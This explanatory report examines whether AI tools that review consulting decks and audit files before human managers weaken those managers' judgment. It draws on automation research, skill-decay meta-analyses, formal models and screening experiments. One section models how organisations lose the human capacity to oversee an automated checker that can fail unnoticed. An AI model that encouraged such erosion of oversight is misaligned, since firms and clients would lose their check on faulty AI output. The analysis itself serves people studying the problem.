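# Does AI First Review Weaken Professional Judgment?

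## How AI came to review professional work first, and what deskilling means

In AI-first review, an AI system checks or rates a piece of work before any human reviewer judges it. Consultancies, banks and audit firms have begun to use AI this way on slide decks, financial statements and audit files, mainly because software can read a long document in minutes. A manager who only reads drafts that an AI has already marked may stop examining them closely, or may in time lose the ability to do so. That loss of ability is usually called deskilling. Researchers have studied it mostly in medicine, software development and education, and much less in consulting and banking. People also use the word for several different problems, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

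### What a first reviewer does

A review chain is the sequence of people and systems that check a piece of work before a firm releases it. In consulting, the chain is short. A strategy project traditionally took a partner, a project leader and four consultants, according to an August 2025 Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *McKinsey Loves its Bots and Proud of It*. Slides move up through that team, and Deckary's *What PowerPoint Add-ins Do McKinsey and Big 4 Consultants Actually Use?*, a blog post from a software seller, lists the review rounds as manager, partner and client preview. Investment banks have much the same chain with different job titles.

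In an invented case, an analyst writes a deck advising a client to start selling home batteries. Slide 4 puts market growth at 8% a year, but slide 19 uses 5%. The forecast also relies on sales figures from a country that subsidises buyers, which the client's country does not. The manager reads the draft, circles the two growth rates and asks why the subsidised market is a fair guide. The analyst fixes the growth rates in a minute and spends two days on the subsidy question before the partner reads the deck.

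The manager has caught two errors, which is the official purpose of the review. The analyst has also learned something, and will probably ask about subsidies unprompted on the next project. The manager has also had more practice at judging an argument, which is easy to overlook because nobody schedules a review to maintain the manager's judgment.

The professions take the training effect seriously. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on banks' plans to cut junior jobs and described decks and valuation models as work that the industry broadly accepts as a necessary way to learn. This is a widely held belief, but it does not establish how much of the repetition a junior needs.

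### Where AI can enter the chain

AI can enter at three points, and the order of events matters more than the software.

AI can comment on the author's draft. The analyst runs the battery deck through a tool before the manager sees it, and the tool flags the clashing growth rates and perhaps the subsidy. This counts as AI-first review because the AI checks the work before any human reviewer does. The manager can still reach an independent judgment, meaning one based on the work itself and formed without seeing the AI's verdict. But the manager gets less practice because the draft arrives with fewer errors. The analyst now gets the correction from a program, and may or may not learn as much from it.

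The AI can also give the reviewer a verdict. A slide deck might reach the manager with a score, a list of suspect slides, or a note that the tool found nothing wrong. This is a stronger form of AI-first review because a manager who has read the verdict can no longer judge the deck independently. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence that the first judgment a person sees has on their own. The manager can still disagree, and a human decision that goes against the AI's recommendation is called an override.

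AI can also check the work after the human has decided. A manager reads the deck, writes down any objections, and only then runs the tool to see what the manager missed. This is not AI-first review. It leaves the manager's judgment independent and still catches slips, but it saves no reading time, which is a large part of what firms hope to save.

The same product can often serve in any of these positions. UpSlide sells its *AI Consistency Check*, a tool inside PowerPoint, as a "second pair of eyes", but it comes second only if the manager reviews the slides before running it.

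AI that does the work itself and leaves a person to review it is harder to classify. When an AI writes a consultant's deck, it is drafting, which is a different subject from first review. The distinction is less clear in auditing, because much of a junior auditor's work is already checking, such as comparing a client's ledger with the invoices behind it. If an AI makes that comparison and the auditor reads the result, the AI has done the auditor's work and also reviewed the client's records first.

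### What firms have announced

Most of the public evidence for AI first review comes from firms' announcements and the web pages of companies that sell the tools. These sources are better evidence of which tools exist than of how often people read a tool's output before reading the work itself.

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced an early version of AI review in 2024. Going Concern's *Maybe AI Will Help KPMG Finally Get Gud at Auditing* reproduced the firm's list of planned features. These included automated quality scoring, in which an AI would assess audit work and send the team feedback for improving it, and automated review of financial statements, to help teams judge whether a client had made the required disclosures.

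McKinsey is the best-known case in consulting. *McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported in June that over 75% of the firm's employees used Lilli, its in-house AI platform, every month. Lilli could draft slides and check that a report had the right tone. The Wall Street Journal published a longer account of the firm on August 2, excerpted in Climateer Investing's *AI Is Coming for the Consultants. Inside McKinsey, ‘This Is Existential.’* (2025). By then McKinsey had about 12,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. *McKinsey Terrified as It Realizes AI Can Do Its Job Perfectly* (Landymore) quotes the Journal's description of one that "checks the logic of a consultant's arguments". That check is more ambitious than matching numbers, and in the battery deck it would cover the subsidy question.

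It is unclear how many consultants use that agent, because the 75% figure is for Lilli as a whole. The firm's most popular agent is a different one, which helps write documents in the house style. Law in Action suggests that a project that once needed four consultants below the leader may now need only two or three, working alongside a few agents.

EY, another of the four large accounting firms, has gone further in public than either. EY (2026) announced on April 7, 2026 that it was building AI agents into the platform its 130,000 audit staff use for 160,000 audits, and that it expected the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. The first tasks described in Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits* were mostly administrative: assigning work, summarising the file, and drafting review notes. EY expected the agents to reconcile documents with outside evidence before the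 end of the year. It also planned an agent that would review auditors' work papers and suggest improvements. The source for that plan is weak. It is Método Viral's *The transformation in auditing has a name*, a marketing site's retelling of a Business Insider interview with Marc Jeschonneck, who leads EY's audit transformation.

These plans change the junior's job. Accountancy Age's *EY’s agentic AI pivot* (2026) described the old role as gathering data and ticking it off by hand, and the new one as reviewing the "logic" of the agent that did the testing. The human auditor stays legally accountable if the agent misses something material. In Accounting Today's *EY leverages AI for audit*, EY partner Michel Porter said that human preparers and reviewers check the AI's work.

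According to Método Viral, Jeschonneck acknowledged that auditors will need considerable experience to review what the reconciliation agents produce, but said juniors do not need to do a task a thousand or ten thousand times before they understand it. New hires will instead practise on realistic audit scenarios, with adaptive learning tools and short videos. EY is betting that this simulated practice can replace the experience juniors used to get from routine work. It may be right, but it has published no test of the idea.

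Software companies sell the same arrangement ready-made. Model ML's *AutoCheck* describes the company's own product for reviewing bank and consultancy decks. A team uploads a deck, along with a style guide if it has one, and chooses which checks to run. The program marks the exact location of errors, warnings and suggestions, draws a heat map of where they cluster, and exports an annotated copy with a summary for sign-off. The company writes that it has automated the final review that a vice president or partner would do, and that teams now "review only the exceptions". Elsewhere, Model ML says its verification runs "before human review".

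Model ML's examples are all inconsistencies: figures that disagree between slides, formatting that varies, and numbers left over from an older version of the financial model. AutoCheck would presumably find the conflicting 8% and 5% figures in the battery deck, but nothing in those examples would catch the subsidy mistake, which is more expensive. A partner who reads only the flagged exceptions would never reach the slide that contains it.

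### Four problems that look alike

Suppose the tool reports no serious issues, the manager signs off, and the client receives a deck with the subsidy problem still in it. At least four different things could have gone wrong, and they look the same from the outside.

The manager may simply have trusted the tool too much that day. Overreliance is accepting AI output that the person should have rejected or checked. Research on automation distinguishes two forms. Automation complacency is checking an automated system's work less than its reliability warrants, and automation bias is favouring the system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own. Missing the subsidy because the tool did not flag it is an omission error. Changing a correct figure because the tool wrongly marked it would be a commission error. These mistakes happen while the AI is in use, and the same manager might review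 as well as ever without it.

Another possibility is that the manager has got worse at the job. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without AI, and deskilling is a fall in unaided performance, caused by using AI, in someone who already had the skill. In that case, the manager would have caught the subsidy three years ago but would miss it now, even with no AI report and plenty of time. The usually suspected cause is skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as a regression through disuse. For measurement, it is better to leave disuse out of the definition, since a person could also get worse by picking up bad habits from the AI.

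A third possibility is that the manager never had the skill. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. A manager whose drafts went through an AI checker from the first week may never have had to defend a forecast to a sceptical senior. Tsim and colleagues add a variant, mis-skilling, in which the learner acquires a flawed competence that is mistaken for real competence. An example would be a manager who has come to believe that a deck is sound when its numbers agree. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, so it offers useful terms for discussing professional review but no estimate of how common these problems are.

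Never-skilling and deskilling both reduce oversight capacity, the supply of people who can judge for themselves whether AI work is sound. Deskilling weakens the skills of a firm's current reviewers, while never-skilling may go unnoticed for years, until the people who trained the old way retire.

Finally, the manager may have been able to see the problem but not looked, or may have seen it and let it go because overriding a clean report means explaining the decision to the partner. In both cases the manager is less willing to judge rather than less able, and the two are hard to tell apart in workplace records. A low override rate could mean that the manager cannot find faults, no longer bothers to look for them, or uses an AI that is usually right. Practice and training might restore a lost ability, but they will do little for someone who has learned that objections are unwelcome. Lower willingness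 can also reduce ability over time, because a manager who stops looking for problems no longer practises finding them.

### Measuring deskilling

Deskilling is a change with a particular cause, so one test on one day cannot show it. The measure is the change in unaided performance after a period of working with AI, minus the change over the same period in a comparable group that worked without it:

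deskilling effect = (AI group after − AI group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Every score in the formula comes from a test with the AI switched off. A negative result means a loss. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

Suppose a consultancy has 60 experienced managers. In January, each of them reviews a deck with planted errors, without AI, and the firm records the share of errors they find. It then picks 30 managers at random to work with AI-first review for six months, while the other 30 carry on as before. In July, everyone reviews a second deck, again without AI.

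| Group | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 managers with AI-first review | 70% | 61% | −9 points |
| 30 managers without it | 69% | 66% | −3 points |

The deskilling effect is −9 − (−3), or −6 percentage points. Without the second group, the firm would have blamed the AI for the full nine-point drop, when three of those points came from something that affected both groups, perhaps a harder deck in July. Assigning the tool by lottery also matters, because managers who chose it themselves might already have been losing interest in close reading.

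The formula can give a negative result for novices who have lost no skill. If new analysts go from 30% to 35% with AI while their colleagues go from 30% to 50% without it, the effect is −15 points even though both groups improved. This is never-skilling, and only the January score distinguishes it from deskilling. A negative result can also reflect low effort, since a manager used to having an AI read first may skim the July deck out of habit. Paying managers for each error they find would help separate effort from skill. If the gap closes, a good part of it came from low effort.

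Measuring the quality of the work a firm sends out cannot replace this test. Suppose the AI catches a share *a* of all errors, and the manager accepts those catches and finds a share *h* of the errors the AI missed. Together they catch *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. If the AI catches 80% and the manager finds 70% of the rest, the total is 94%. If the manager's share falls to 61%, the total is still about 92%. If the software company then improves the AI to catch 85%, the total rises to just over 94%, slightly higher than at the start, even though the manager has become clearly worse at finding errors.

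Real quality figures have the same limitation. EY's findings rate in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, Accounting Today reported. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. The finished audits improved, but people and software produced them together, so we can't tell from the figure whether the auditors themselves got better, stayed the same or got worse. Tsim and colleagues relay a similar example from a hospital, where a second-year resident had an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

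Asking people to rate their own skill is not a reliable substitute either. In a 2019 study cited by Tsim and colleagues, 95% to 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done on simulated patient cases. Those students were beginners, and a manager with fifteen years of practice may be a better judge of their own work.

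## What theories of automation and skill predict

Most of the theory that bears on AI-first review comes from research on pilots and plant operators, who supervised automatic systems decades before consultants did. It predicts that people will check work less carefully once a machine has checked it, and that over the years they will lose some of the skill needed to check carefully. A rival theory treats an AI's comments as a kind of teaching and predicts that people who receive more of them will improve. How well these theories apply to a consultancy depends on how similar a manager reading a draft is to an operator watching a control panel.

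### Why people check less after a machine has checked

The simplest reason is that the reviewer has fewer errors to find. Suppose a 40-slide draft of the battery deck contains ten errors, and an AI removes eight of them before the manager opens the file. The manager used to meet an error every four slides and now meets one every twenty. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms, cites "vigilance" experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which leaves open who notices when the alarm stops working.

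The half-hour figure applies to people watching displays. It does not apply to managers reviewing documents, who turn pages, ask questions and can take breaks, though their attention probably declines over time too. Requiring proof of attention may not help much. Plants often made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A manager can likewise tick a sign-off box under an AI's report without taking in what it says.

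A manager's other work also competes for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and explained both through attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one. On this account, a manager with one deck and a free afternoon might read it properly whatever the AI reported, but with three decks and a client call at four, the same manager will spend the time on work that no machine has checked. Shifting some attention this way is sensible, and only shifting too much counts as complacency.

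Experience and reminders to stay critical may not protect a firm's managers from automation bias. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise the 2010 review as finding that experts show this bias too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

Trust then reinforces itself. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Each AI report that seems right gives a manager a reason to read a little less next time, and a manager who reads less has fewer chances to catch the AI's mistakes. The AI's record then looks better to the manager than it is. Slow feedback makes this worse in consulting. If the battery forecast is wrong, the client may find out two years later from poor sales, and nobody is likely to trace the shortfall to a slide about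 a subsidised country. A manager who has just read that a deck scored nine out of ten will also tend to start from that number when judging it, an anchoring effect that several experiments have tested directly.

AI can also remove the signs that once showed reviewers where to look. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, an opinion article for accountants, argues that the areas needing scrutiny are harder to find because AI output looks excellent everywhere. Bainbridge described a similar problem in process plants, where an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. In the battery deck, the clash between 8% and 5% was a minor error, but a manager who asked where the two figures came from might have found the sales data from the subsidised market. If an AI fixes the clash first, slide 19 improves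 but the manager loses that clue. It is unclear how often small errors lead reviewers to large ones.

### When AI-first review still catches more errors

A firm can be better off with AI review even if its managers check less carefully, because the AI can catch more errors than the managers stop finding. Suppose a manager working alone catches 60 of every 100 errors and an AI catches 80. If the manager reads as carefully as before, they find 60% of the 20 errors the AI missed, which adds 12 for a total of 92. If the manager relaxes and finds only 20% of those 20, they add 4 for a total of 84, which is still more than the 60 they would catch alone.

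The result is different for errors the AI is bad at finding. Suppose it catches only 10 of every 100 mistaken assumptions, such as the subsidy problem.

| Errors caught per 100 | Manager alone | AI, then an independent manager | AI, then a relaxed manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI is good at (it catches 80) | 60 | 92 | 84 |
| Errors the AI is bad at (it catches 10) | 60 | 64 | 28 |

With a relaxed manager, the firm now catches fewer than half as many mistaken assumptions as it did before it bought the AI.

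The point at which the AI stops paying for itself is easy to derive. Let *a* be the AI's catch rate, *h* the manager's rate when working alone, and *k* the relaxed manager's rate on the errors the AI missed. AI-first review beats the manager alone when

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k* > *h*

Collecting the terms in *a* gives *a*(1 − *k*) > *h* − *k*, and therefore

*a* > (*h* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

With *h* at 0.6 and *k* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, so an AI that catches more than half of the errors makes up for this manager's relaxation. If the manager stops reading altogether, *k* is zero and the AI has to catch more than 60% of the errors, the share the manager would catch alone. If the manager does not relax at all, the threshold is zero and an AI that catches any errors helps.

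This is a low standard because it compares AI-first review only with having no AI. In the first row of the table, the relaxed manager easily meets it but still lets through eight errors per 100 that an independent manager would have caught.

A firm can also catch more errors in total and still be worse off. Suppose that 90 of every 100 errors are ordinary ones, which the AI is good at catching, and 10 are mistaken assumptions. The manager alone catches 60 errors. The AI and a relaxed manager together catch about 78, including 21.6 more ordinary errors but 3.2 fewer mistaken assumptions. The firm is worse off if a mistaken assumption does more than 6.75 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That seems quite possible in the battery deck, where the subsidy question took far longer to fix than the growth rates.

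Much of this predicted damage would occur only if the manager relaxed equally on everything. A manager who knew that the AI was good at matching numbers but bad at questioning assumptions could skim for mismatched numbers, study the assumptions and lose very little. But the manager would have to know the AI's weaknesses, which can change with each new version.

The total of 92 also depends on the assumption that the manager is equally likely to find an error whether or not the AI found it. That is probably too generous, because some errors are hard for everyone. If 56 of the 60 errors the manager would catch alone are among the 80 the AI caught, careful reading adds only 4, and the total is 84, the same as the relaxed manager's earlier total. Depending on the overlap, the total with a careful manager who catches 60 alone could be anywhere from 80 to 100.

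The break-even formula still works when errors overlap, provided *k* is the manager's actual catch rate on errors the AI missed. If overlap lowers *k* to 0.05, the AI has to catch about 58% of errors instead of 50%. Gan and Gan point out that errors can overlap when a reviewer and a second AI model rely on the same incorrect reference material. They also note that overlap and deference are hard to tell apart in test scores, because both make the person and the AI do worse together than their separate results would predict.

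### The hardest cases and the least practice

These calculations hold the manager's own skill fixed, but Bainbridge's larger argument was that automation changes it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often with little thought about whether the remaining tasks make a sensible job. The operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual. But the operator has had less practice because the machine has been doing the ordinary work.

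Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as to handling controls. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing the results. If AI reviewed consulting decks first, managers would no longer catch easy errors such as clashing growth rates. They would still have to judge harder questions, such as whether a subsidised market is a fair guide, but they would read fewer whole decks and so get less practice at answering them.

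Some of an operator's knowledge also needs rebuilding every day. Bainbridge reported that operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a manager who reads all forty slides learns how the argument fits together and uses that understanding when slide 31 looks odd. Opening only the three slides that an AI has flagged gives the manager much less context for judging them.

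Bainbridge also worried about what is now called never-skilling. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge suspected that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

A control room operator may have seconds to stabilise a plant, while a manager can take an afternoon, telephone the analyst and look up the subsidy rules. Bainbridge's points about reaction times and manual control therefore matter little here. The argument about practice carries over better because it does not depend on speed.

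Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. This somewhat supports EY's plan to train new auditors on realistic scenarios. But Bainbridge warned that people taught this kind of knowledge in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. Short videos would therefore be a poor substitute for practice. She also warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

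### How quickly unused skills fade

Psychologists have since measured how fast people lose skills they do not use. The standard reference is a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Arthur and colleagues. According to Gan and Gan, it found that skills decay without use, and that they decay faster on cognitive tasks and tasks judged by accuracy than on physical ones. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation that set out to replicate the 1998 results, reports that earlier reviews agreed that people generally lose more skill the longer they go without practice. But those reviews relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about a manager who has relied on an AI for three years.

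*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, covers longer periods without practice and pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. When people didn't use a skill, their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or roughly one standard deviation a year, and their speed fell by 0.06 a month. They lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

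Applying the 6.5 months to managers would be a mistake, because judging whether a forecast rests on a fair comparison is not a physical skill. Tatel counted only skills that involve a physical action, such as inserting a breathing tube, and left out tests in which people recite a procedure or recognise the right answer.

Research on workplace training comes closer. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results from 35 manuscripts and found a moderate overall loss (effect size −0.38). The loss was greatest for tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical work, such as reviewing a deck, and smallest for physically demanding tasks that needed little thought. After gaps of more than a day, effect sizes ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 and did not rise steadily with the length of the gap, although a regression in the same analysis did link longer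 gaps to greater loss. These results give some reason to expect reviewing skill to fade, but no usable estimate of how quickly.

Gan and Gan cite a supporting 2014 study of airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than they kept the mental skills that manual flight requires.

Evaluative judgment should decline more slowly than the skills in these studies. People in a decay study usually learn a skill and then stop using it. A manager with an AI reviewer still reads decks, questions analysts and argues with clients, and may have fifteen years of practice rather than a short course. The loss will most likely be uneven. The manager will probably still know what a sound market forecast needs, because that comes up in every client meeting. Searching an unmarked page for problems is the skill most exposed to decay, because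 the AI takes over that task.

### What formal models add

How much skill a firm keeps also depends on how much practice it is willing to pay for. The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, modelled this choice in the paper already mentioned. In the model, an organisation has human reviewers and an automated checker that sometimes fails. Each period, it decides how much routine checking people should keep doing for practice and how much training to buy. Reviewers lose some skill every period, and new training takes effect only later. In the main example, the organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses and correctly foresees the loss of skill, so neither complacency nor self-deception can explain the model's results.

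The model measures detection with *d*′ ("d-prime"), a standard index of how well someone separates faulty work from sound work:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

*d*′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, which people without the specialist training would manage, is 0.25. The best of the three checkers in the example contributes 16, and an organisation that owns it ends up keeping human skill of only 0.48. While the checker works, the three values add up to 16.73, so *d*′ is about 4.1, and reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of sound work catch 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the sum drops to 0.73, *d*′ is about 0.85, and reviewers with the same rate of wrong flags catch 21.5%.

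| Checker | Routine practice kept | Human skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated, and the reason for the pattern matters more than the exact figures. When the checker finds almost everything, another hour of human practice prevents very few errors, so the organisation stops paying for it. Stopping saves money overall, because the organisation with the best checker has lower expected costs even after counting the errors it misses when the checker fails.

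A firm that bears only part of the harm from its errors keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, a firm that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of its errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for a firm that bears all of it. Promising to retrain people later does not solve the problem either. Suppose a firm needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes effect only in the fourth period after a failure. The firm has to start with a skill level of about 1.37, because three periods of decay will reduce that to 1.

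Gan and Gan assume that the organisation notices the failure and starts rebuilding at once, which is why the last column of the table looks much better than the one before it. An AI reviewer in a consultancy is more likely to fail without visible signs. One that has worked well on ordinary consumer markets may fail on a subsidised one, and its report will look the same as always. A firm that does not notice the failure has no reason to start rebuilding, so it would stay near the low figure.

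The result also holds only if the person and the checker substitute for each other. Gan and Gan accept that some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and a firm with such a tool might have good reason to keep more skill.

Other recent models differ mainly in what they assume about learning. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI help and human effort as perfect substitutes. More help therefore reduces effort, which reduces skill in the long run, so the loss of skill follows almost directly from the assumption. Even so, output does not fall in that model if people forget slowly enough. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the firm chooses whether to keep workers engaged. Workers who leave the task to the AI lose skill, while those kept engaged learn from the cases they handle with it. Both effects are larger for people further below the AI's level, so juniors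 can gain or lose the most skill.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) adds the feedback loop that learned trust would produce. People delegate more work when the AI outperforms them, their skill gradually declines from lack of practice, and the AI's advantage grows. In that model, the long-run danger comes from this loop rather than from AI help itself.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends the "augmentation trap" of Caosun and Aral, a model in which a manager can rationally give up a worker's long-run skill for more output now. The firm in Catrinescu's model has both juniors and seniors. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks the AI does not cover, so they have less to practise on as the AI covers more. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, while its capacity for work the AI cannot do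 has fallen by 41%. The dates depend heavily on the chosen settings, but the order of events is a useful warning that a firm can lose the people who can do the hard work well before its output falls.

None of these models is evidence that skill loss is happening. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fit its equations to observed declines in four fields, including a fall in polyp detection among doctors who had used AI for colonoscopies. But it estimated a parameter from a single time point in each field, which the paper notes leaves zero degrees of freedom. A model fitted that way would match almost any decline. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either a decline or an improvement in human reasoning, and it describes irreversible decline as an unsettled hypothesis.

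### Epistemic de-skilling

The formal models represent skill as a single number. In *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (Academy of Management Review, August 2026), Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian and two colleagues focus more on what managers' skill consists of. "Phronesis" is a Greek term for practical wisdom, which they think managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with other people. They use "epistemic de-skilling" to mean the gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities in people who hand too much of their thinking to generative AI.

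The University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, describes a proposed process in which a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. The manager stops asking important questions, looking for other views and learning from real encounters, and comes to depend on answers that lack context. In the battery case, such a manager might never call the analyst to ask why the team chose that country, and so would miss anything the analyst could have taught them about subsidies. This goes further than skill decay because the manager misses new experience as well as practice. Their judgment could fall behind even if their existing skills did not fade.

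The same theory predicts that AI can strengthen judgment when managers use it to challenge their assumptions, explore other scenarios and test their reasoning. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic up-skilling". AI systems often struggle to explain their answers, and a manager who has to fill in the missing explanation will think harder about the decision. The researchers expect up-skilling mainly where managers know they will have to justify their decisions, and say it takes persistent effort.

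AI-first review seems to meet the conditions for both de-skilling and up-skilling. Firms adopt it to save time, which favours de-skilling, but partners and auditors remain answerable for the result, which favours up-skilling. The theory does not predict which effect will prevail in a given firm.

The theory also has two weaknesses. Accountability may push a manager towards the AI's verdict, since "the tool found nothing wrong" is a ready-made defence if the client complains. And the beneficial process relies on the manager noticing gaps in an explanation, but a system that gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer leaves little to notice. The theory is still useful for predicting that harm should be looked for among hurried managers who never have to explain why they agreed with the AI.

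### The case that AI review builds skill

A firm could reasonably expect AI-first review to make its people better, because juniors in most firms get too little feedback on their drafts. A busy manager may return a deck two days later with three comments, all on the worst slides. An AI can comment on every slide within minutes, while the analyst still remembers why they wrote it, and the analyst can try again before anyone senior sees the result. Bainbridge's account of skill partly supports this expectation, since she argues that people build knowledge through use and feedback. *Managing the Human Fallback* includes the same idea in its equations, in which engaged workers learn from AI-assisted cases and those with the most room to grow learn the most.

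Some evidence suggests that the effect of AI on learning depends on whether the learner still has to do the thinking. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies of programmers and students in which those who delegated whole tasks to AI lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of working with AI preserved learning. *The enrichment paradox* cites an experiment in which an AI tutor that gave hints without answers led to no later decline in performance.

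The analyst who writes the battery deck meets that condition, because they have made an attempt that the AI's comments can correct. A manager who opens the deck with the AI's report attached has not yet judged anything, so the report has no judgment to correct and replaces the one they would have made. The feedback theory is therefore quite persuasive for juniors who write drafts but much less so for the managers above them, unless the managers form a view before reading the report.

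Analysts also learn from feedback only what it covers. If an AI reliably flags mismatched figures, analysts will learn to match their figures, but if it rarely questions an assumption, they may conclude that their assumptions are fine. Tsim and colleagues call this false competence mis-skilling. The feedback argument therefore gets stronger as AI reviewers get better at criticising reasoning.

The history of earlier tools is another reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It also notes that Plato condemned writing on much the same grounds that people now use against AI, though few would say that literacy made people think worse. These examples are good reasons to doubt that handing over a mental task must weaken the mind. But a calculator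 leaves the student to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense, while an AI that rates the logic of a deck takes over some of that judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as an open question whether generative AI will follow the older pattern.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that handing routine work to AI can, in principle, let people spend more time on creative and strategic work. Reviewers would spend less time on formatting and more on subsidies. In the earlier example, suppose the AI still catches only 10 of every 100 mistaken assumptions, but the manager now has time to find 75% of the rest instead of 60%. Together they would catch 77 or 78, compared with 60 for the manager alone. The manager would also get more practice at the hardest part of the job.

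This depends on what the firm does with the hours it saves. It may use some of them to make teams smaller, as the reports about McKinsey suggest. If it gives each manager twice as many decks, managers will have the heavy, divided workload under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

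## Experiments in which a human reviewer sees the AI's verdict first

If the theories of complacency and anchoring are right, a manager who reads an AI's verdict first will move towards it and search the rest of the document less. Researchers have tested this by comparing the decisions of reviewers who saw the verdict with those of reviewers who did not. The main experiments studied software developers, pathologists, recruiters and people who screen start-up proposals. Separate experiments tested how consultants respond to an AI's arguments. Because the AI was present while people worked, usually for a single sitting, the main experiments can measure overreliance and anchoring but not deskilling.

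### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

The experiment closest to a manager reading a deck took place at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds start-ups with a social purpose. Its staff normally screen out about half the applications before outside judges read the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 applications picked at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 health challenge. The screeners were 72 experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly business undergraduates.

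To pass, an application had to meet five criteria. Three were fairly objective: it had to be at the prototype stage or later, address the challenge and depend on technology. The two subjective criteria were that it be complete and intelligible, and that it be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, judged every application in advance and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's verdict only, or the verdict with written reasons. Everyone could read the full application while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

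Across 3,002 decisions, screeners without AI passed 68% of proposals. Those who saw only the AI's verdict passed 62%, and those who also saw its reasons passed 57%. Overall, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. The table shows the share of proposals that screeners passed for each AI recommendation.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
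|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Written reasons mattered only in the bottom row, the proposals that GPT-4 wanted to reject on subjective grounds. Screeners working alone passed about three quarters of those proposals. Seeing only the verdict cut that to 56%, and adding reasons cut it by roughly another 12 points. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. A screener can check whether a start-up has a prototype, but whether its application deserves an hour of someone's time is a matter of opinion, which a well-written paragraph can change. In the battery deck, the clashing growth rates resemble the objective criteria, and the subsidy question is closer to the subjective ones. A written AI report would probably influence the manager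 most on the subsidy question, where the firm most needs the manager's own view.

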